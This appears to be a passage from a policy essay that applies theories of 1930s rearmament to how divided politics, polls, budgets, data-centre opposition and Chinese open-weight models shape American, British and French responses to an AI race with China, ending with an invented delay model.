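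A government that fears China will want to build AI quickly, while one that fears uncontrolled AI will want limits that China also accepts. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), for example, calls on all nations to agree that humans must keep control. British leaders who ranked the threats from Germany, Japan and Italy differently were slow to agree on a response. Governments that rank China and uncontrolled AI differently may be equally slow, but this is an inference from the British case, and no study of AI policy has shown it.

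*The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) tested the supposed American consensus on China by surveying 1,270 foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public. Respondents rated the threat from China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure projects abroad, on a scale from 0 to 6. People who had made policy under Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump rated it about a point higher than academics, think-tank researchers and the public did. Republicans rated it higher than Democrats in every group. The gap was 0.28 points among the public and widest, at 1.05 points, among the policymakers, whose agreement a government would need. The survey is weak evidence about AI because it dates from December 2022 and concerned ports and railways.

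Lin and Ralston think this disagreement may be healthy. They cite Jennifer Mitzen and Schweller, who argue that misplaced certainty, rather than uncertainty, sometimes drives states into tragic competition. A lack of consensus can slow balancing against a real threat, but it can also keep a country from overbalancing against an exaggerated one.

Congress has come closest to agreement on chips. Senate Democrats pressed Trump over export controls when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In November, a spy scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson then spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The scandal seems to have hardened opinion much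 as the German occupation of Prague did in 1939.

The executive branch still decides which sales to approve. It tightened one rule in November, but Huang soon returned to Nvidia, reportedly with Vance's help. In *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026), Congressman Don Bacon says Congress has yet to establish which chips went to China and who authorised the sales. Another Republican, Mike Turner, complains that the administration has not shared the information House members need for oversight. Consensus in Congress cannot produce an adequate response if the White House can block it and legislators do not know which sales the administration has approved.

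### Promoting, restraining and regulating AI

The American government has been trying to promote and restrain AI at the same time. In September 2026 Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts even with Xi's. Yet senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that wanted other countries to follow its lead on AI while it was divided at home. By October a new task force on "super intelligence" had to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

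Despite that word, these reports do not establish low elite cohesion in Schweller's sense, because they describe a quarrel about AI rather than lasting camps. The division between Republicans and Democrats fits the definition better, because it covers almost every issue. In September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described a consensus on federal AI regulation as "almost unimaginable this year".

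Divisions can also distort the information a government receives. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at an independent Commerce Department centre for AI standards were asked to report informally to a White House office. If such a centre lost its independence, the president could get a less reliable estimate of how far ahead a rival was. French ministers had a similar problem in the 1930s, when Gamelin and Daladier were reluctant to share intelligence. The comparison is an inference, since nobody has shown that the American centre has changed its findings.

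Britain's AI policy has shifted in emphasis more than the country has divided over it. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government then postponed a bill while it tried to attract investors. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Burnham's warning moves policy back towards restraint.

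France hosted the Paris summit and, like China, signed the declaration. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce private investment and promise simpler rules. France has its own developer of large models, Mistral, so it has a stake in light regulation. But much of the law is European, so a French government that wanted to change course quickly would need the consent of other states as well as its own parliament.

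### Majorities and elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which gives them power over legislation, spending and nominations for Trump's last two years (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They could end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, according to an early estimate (Hashim 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). With that many, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and eleven Republican senators and 29 House Republicans to override a presidential veto.

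Trump is not vulnerable in Schweller's sense, because he cannot stand again and an unfriendly Congress does not remove a president. The difficulty, as in Taiwan, is that he and Congress can block each other's programmes. Hashim nevertheless expects a strong AI law in early 2027, partly because the election defeat may persuade Trump and other Republicans to change their position. If so, the election would have made agreement easier even though it divided the government.

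Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024 and does not have to call an election until 2029. That majority prevented opposition parties from bringing the government down, but it did not keep Keir Starmer in office, and Burnham had replaced him as prime minister by November 2026. Chamberlain's experience suggests that a secure prime minister could act quickly against an AI leader, or could just as easily persist with a mistaken policy.

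France is the democracy whose politics today most resemble its own in the 1930s. Michel Barnier's government fell in December 2024 after three months. François Bayrou proposed savings of about €44 billion and lost a confidence vote by 364 to 194 in September 2025. Sébastien Lecornu resigned after 27 days, returned within the same week, and suspended an unpopular increase in the retirement age so that the Socialists would let his government survive. The next presidential election is in spring 2027.

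Even so, France raised its defence budget by more than €6 billion for 2026. Lecornu had run the armed forces ministry for over three years before becoming prime minister, which provided continuity similar to Daladier's. As in September 1936, the parties that could have blocked the increase mostly accepted it. Disputes over pensions and taxes can evidently bring down French cabinets without stopping rearmament. French governments could probably also fund an AI programme if the parties saw it as defence and not as a gift to technology companies.

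### Jobs and data centres

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten respondents wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Supporters of both parties shared these aims but differed over competition with other countries.

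In a Politico poll from the same month, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split on whether to accept falling behind to reduce that risk, and that Trump's voters especially wanted to keep the lead. People gave these answers while the United States was ahead. British opinion moved towards rearmament during 1938 as the danger became clearer, and American opinion might move similarly if China took the lead.

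Candidates have reason to heed voters' concerns about AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on it. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), by the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, argues that voters backed such guardrails in the midterms. Hashim, however, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If Hashim is right, candidates could read too much into the midterms, as Baldwin may have done with the East Fulham by-election. A politician who overestimates how much voters care about AI may be as cautious as one whose voters do care.

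Opposition to data centres has already had more direct effects. Stokel-Walker cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 42% of registered voters said limiting data centre construction was very important or their most important issue. In November, voters passed over 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centre capacity.

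People who object to data centres because of noise, water use or higher electricity bills can still trust one another and accept the constitution, so their opposition is not low social cohesion as Schweller defines it. But a data centre needs land and power from a particular community, much as an army needs recruits, and American law gives that community many ways to refuse. This opposition would slow the building of computing power but would not affect export controls or the protection of laboratories from theft.

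British ministers can override such objections more easily. In May 2025 they approved a data centre at Abbots Langley, north of London, that the local council had refused. France has the weakest governments of the three countries, but it may have the most electricity to spare. Its net electricity exports reached 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, equivalent to about ten gigawatts running all year.

Fear for jobs could delay the adoption of AI as well as construction. British engineering unions in the 1930s resisted letting less skilled workers do skilled work, and gave way only as war came. Public employees who expect AI to replace them may similarly resist its use in ministries and armed forces, although the polls covered general priorities and not this kind of resistance.

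### Public money and private money

Governments spend little on AI compared with their other commitments and with what companies spend. The amounts in the table cover different years and purposes, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Country | Public money for AI | Larger claims on the budget | Private money |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $3 billion a year for civilian research; the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026 | Nearly $1 trillion in interest in 2025, more than defence | Four technology companies planned about $650 billion of investment in 2026 |
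| Britain | £2 billion in the 2025 spending review, for several years | Over £100 billion a year in interest; over £300 billion in benefits and pensions | American technology firms pledged £31 billion in September 2025 |
| France | About €2.5 billion in the France 2030 investment plan | Over €50 billion a year in interest; about €57 billion for defence in 2026 | Investors pledged €109 billion in February 2025 |

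All three countries owe roughly a year's national output or more, and their voters strongly resist cuts to existing benefits. In July 2025 the British government abandoned most of its planned cuts to disability benefits after its own MPs rebelled, despite a majority of more than 150. The original plan would have saved about £5 billion a year by the end of the decade. When the government raised defence spending that year, it paid for the increase by cutting foreign aid, which loses few votes. This resembles the case Trubowitz and Harris describe of a secure leader whose supporters prefer domestic spending.

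At the present scale, though, debt is a poor excuse for not spending more. Britain's £2 billion programme takes well under a thousandth of public spending each year. The closest parallel is 1934, when ministers halved the army's request but could afford a tax cut. Debt would become a real limit if Britain tried to match American companies, whose planned investment for 2026 came to about £480 billion, more than the whole British benefits bill.

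Private investment in AI removes much of the need to raise money through taxes. Analysts expected AI spending to remain strong in 2027 despite the Democrats' midterm victory, according to *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026). Interwar governments had no comparable source of private funding. Aircraft firms mostly waited for government orders, so a parliament could keep factories idle by refusing money.

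But companies also decide what to build, where to put it and whom to serve. Nvidia's wish to sell chips to China shows that their interests can conflict with balancing. Taliaferro's definition of extraction includes requisition as well as taxes, and a government in a crisis might have to requisition computing power that its citizens' savings have already paid for. The Defense Production Act of 1950 helps in the United States by letting the president put government orders ahead of private ones. Britain and France would find requisition harder because foreign companies own or finance much of the promised capacity. Seizing a data centre also would not give a government the next version of the models in it.

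Private investors can also withdraw their money, as they did from France under Blum. If they lost confidence in AI, governments would have to replace that money just as tax revenue was falling. This too is an inference from the 1930s, but it points to a risk that a count of planned data centres would not show.

### Ideology and Chinese models

Haas's theory suggests that cooperating with China would be easier in one way than cooperating with the Soviet Union was in 1939. Hardly anyone in the three countries votes for a party that wants to copy the Chinese system, whereas the French Communists had a large following in the late 1930s. Susceptibility to ideological change is therefore low, and a leader who made an agreement with Beijing would not strengthen revolutionaries at home.

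Shared ideology should nevertheless keep the democracies together. British and French leaders' beliefs are much closer to American ones than to Chinese ones, so the theory predicts that they would side with Washington against a Chinese AI leader with less hesitation than Chamberlain showed about allying with Moscow. But if European leaders came to see the American government as hostile to their own political values, they would be closer to the pattern Haas associates with Britain in the 1930s, in which leaders divide and delay.

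A wider coalition would be harder to form. The political scientist Daniel Drezner quotes a later essay in which Haas argues that, compared with the Cold War, fewer illiberal governments in Asia now feel closer to the United States than to its rival. Drezner also cites a 2022 survey of South-East Asian elites in which 43% said they would choose China over the United States if they had to align with one. Their governments matter to the balance of power in AI because Chinese companies can rent computing power in third countries.

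In Haas's account, a shared danger pushes ideological enemies together. Uncontrolled AI could be such a danger, so a similar logic may apply to an agreement with China to limit dangerous AI, even though it would not be an alliance against another state. Low susceptibility removes one obstacle to a deal, but leaders who think Beijing would cheat will still want verification before they accept limits.

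Companies can use Chinese AI without any government choosing an ally. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published an investigation of Chinese open-weight models. The report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China found that American firms were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. It examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor. The three used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

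The chairmen compare this with two earlier failures, writing that in both cases the response "came far too late." In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress eventually paid $5 billion to replace it, but approved the first of that money only in December 2020. Chinese drones from DJI spread in the same way.

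None of Schweller's four conditions explains the Huawei delay very well. Both parties held power during those eight years, and distrust of China was growing in each. The carriers saved money immediately, while the danger was uncertain and would fall on the whole country. Anievas and Narizny, who trace policy to economic interests, would find this less surprising than Schweller would.

The chairmen warn in the report that a company which adopts a model also imports its developers' priorities and assumptions, which resembles Haas's idea of susceptibility. Their evidence about dependence and security is more concrete. Some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The report also describes breaches at several South Korean banks and other institutions in autumn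 2026 by an attacker using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The breaches show that attackers can use the models to do harm, but they are not evidence that the Chinese government ordered an attack.

The chairmen also conclude in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) that American firms lack a domestic alternative at the price and performance the market demands. They recommend building one, finding out which models are in use and working with allies. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open-source models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Measures like these may pass more easily than new taxes or data centres because voters have to give up little for them.

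### An invented example of delay

Arvenia is an invented democracy that faces a hostile AI leader. At the start, the leader's AI systems do twice as much useful work as Arvenia's, and this ratio doubles every 12 months until Arvenia's new data centres start running. Arvenia takes 6 months to recognise the danger, 18 to agree on a response, 6 to fund it and 24 to build the data centres, which is 54 months in all. By then the leader's systems do about 45 times as much useful work as Arvenia's (2 × 2^(54/12) ≈ 45).

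If instead private companies have already built the data centres, and the government needs only 3 months to take over some of their capacity, the whole response takes 33 months and the leader's advantage reaches 13 to 1. The table shows how much Arvenia would gain in each case by halving the time one step takes.

| Step that takes half as long | Leader's advantage if Arvenia must build | Leader's advantage if data centres exist |
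|---|---|---|
| None | 45 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| Recognise | 38 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| Agree | 27 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Fund | 38 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| Build or take over | 23 to 1 | 12 to 1 |

A month's delay does the same harm at any step, so the longest step matters most. That is construction if Arvenia has to build data centres, with agreement close behind, but agreement by a wide margin if the data centres already exist. Private investment in data centres therefore shortens the total delay but makes political division a larger share of the problem.

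Arvenia can also order too little capacity. If its parties agree in month 24 to match the leader's output at that date, the new capacity takes another 30 months to be ready. During that time the leader's output grows almost sixfold, assuming Arvenia's stays level. In Pischedda's account, British leaders made a similar mistake when they asked whether Britain would become better armed, rather than whether it would gain on Germany.

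The doubling time is the most important assumption. If the advantage doubled only every 48 months, the slowest response would leave the leader ahead by about 4 to 1, and political delay would do modest harm. If the advantage doubled every two months, even a response completed within a year would leave Arvenia behind by 128 to 1. Arvenia could then protect itself only with measures it had already prepared.

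Only one of these numbers, the two years for construction, comes from a source. It is the American average. The 18 months for agreement are invented but not pessimistic, since Britain took about three times as long to agree on its continental army, and Congress took eight years to start paying for the removal of Huawei's equipment.

### Where the comparison with the 1930s fails

The speed of AI progress could make domestic delay either more harmful than it was in the 1930s or almost harmless. According to the House report, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software attacks at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 found a much wider gap in hacking, so the Zhipu result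 alone doesn't establish how quickly laggards catch up. If they usually need only months, the leader's advantage does not keep doubling, and a slow parliament has time to recover. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, the advantage could become decisive between two elections.

Schweller's elite is the people who make policy, which in Britain in 1937 meant ministers, officials and service chiefs. Because private companies build AI, an American response to a Chinese lead would also depend on a few company executives, who can refuse a contract, move a project or lobby for exports. A researcher who studied only the cabinet and Congress could find a consensus and still predict the response wrongly.

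AI's military value is uncertain, because no war has yet shown what a large lead is worth. Governments in the 1930s faced a similar problem, since they could count bombers but did not know what bombing would do. In 1937 British planners expected German air raids to kill about 600,000 people in the first 60 days of a war. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians in all of the Second World War. The government still rearmed, but its exaggerated fear led it to favour the air force and anti-aircraft guns over the army, which could have helped keep German bombers at a distance. Uncertainty about AI could likewise lead governments to spend heavily on the most frightening capability and neglect cheaper defences that would protect them better.
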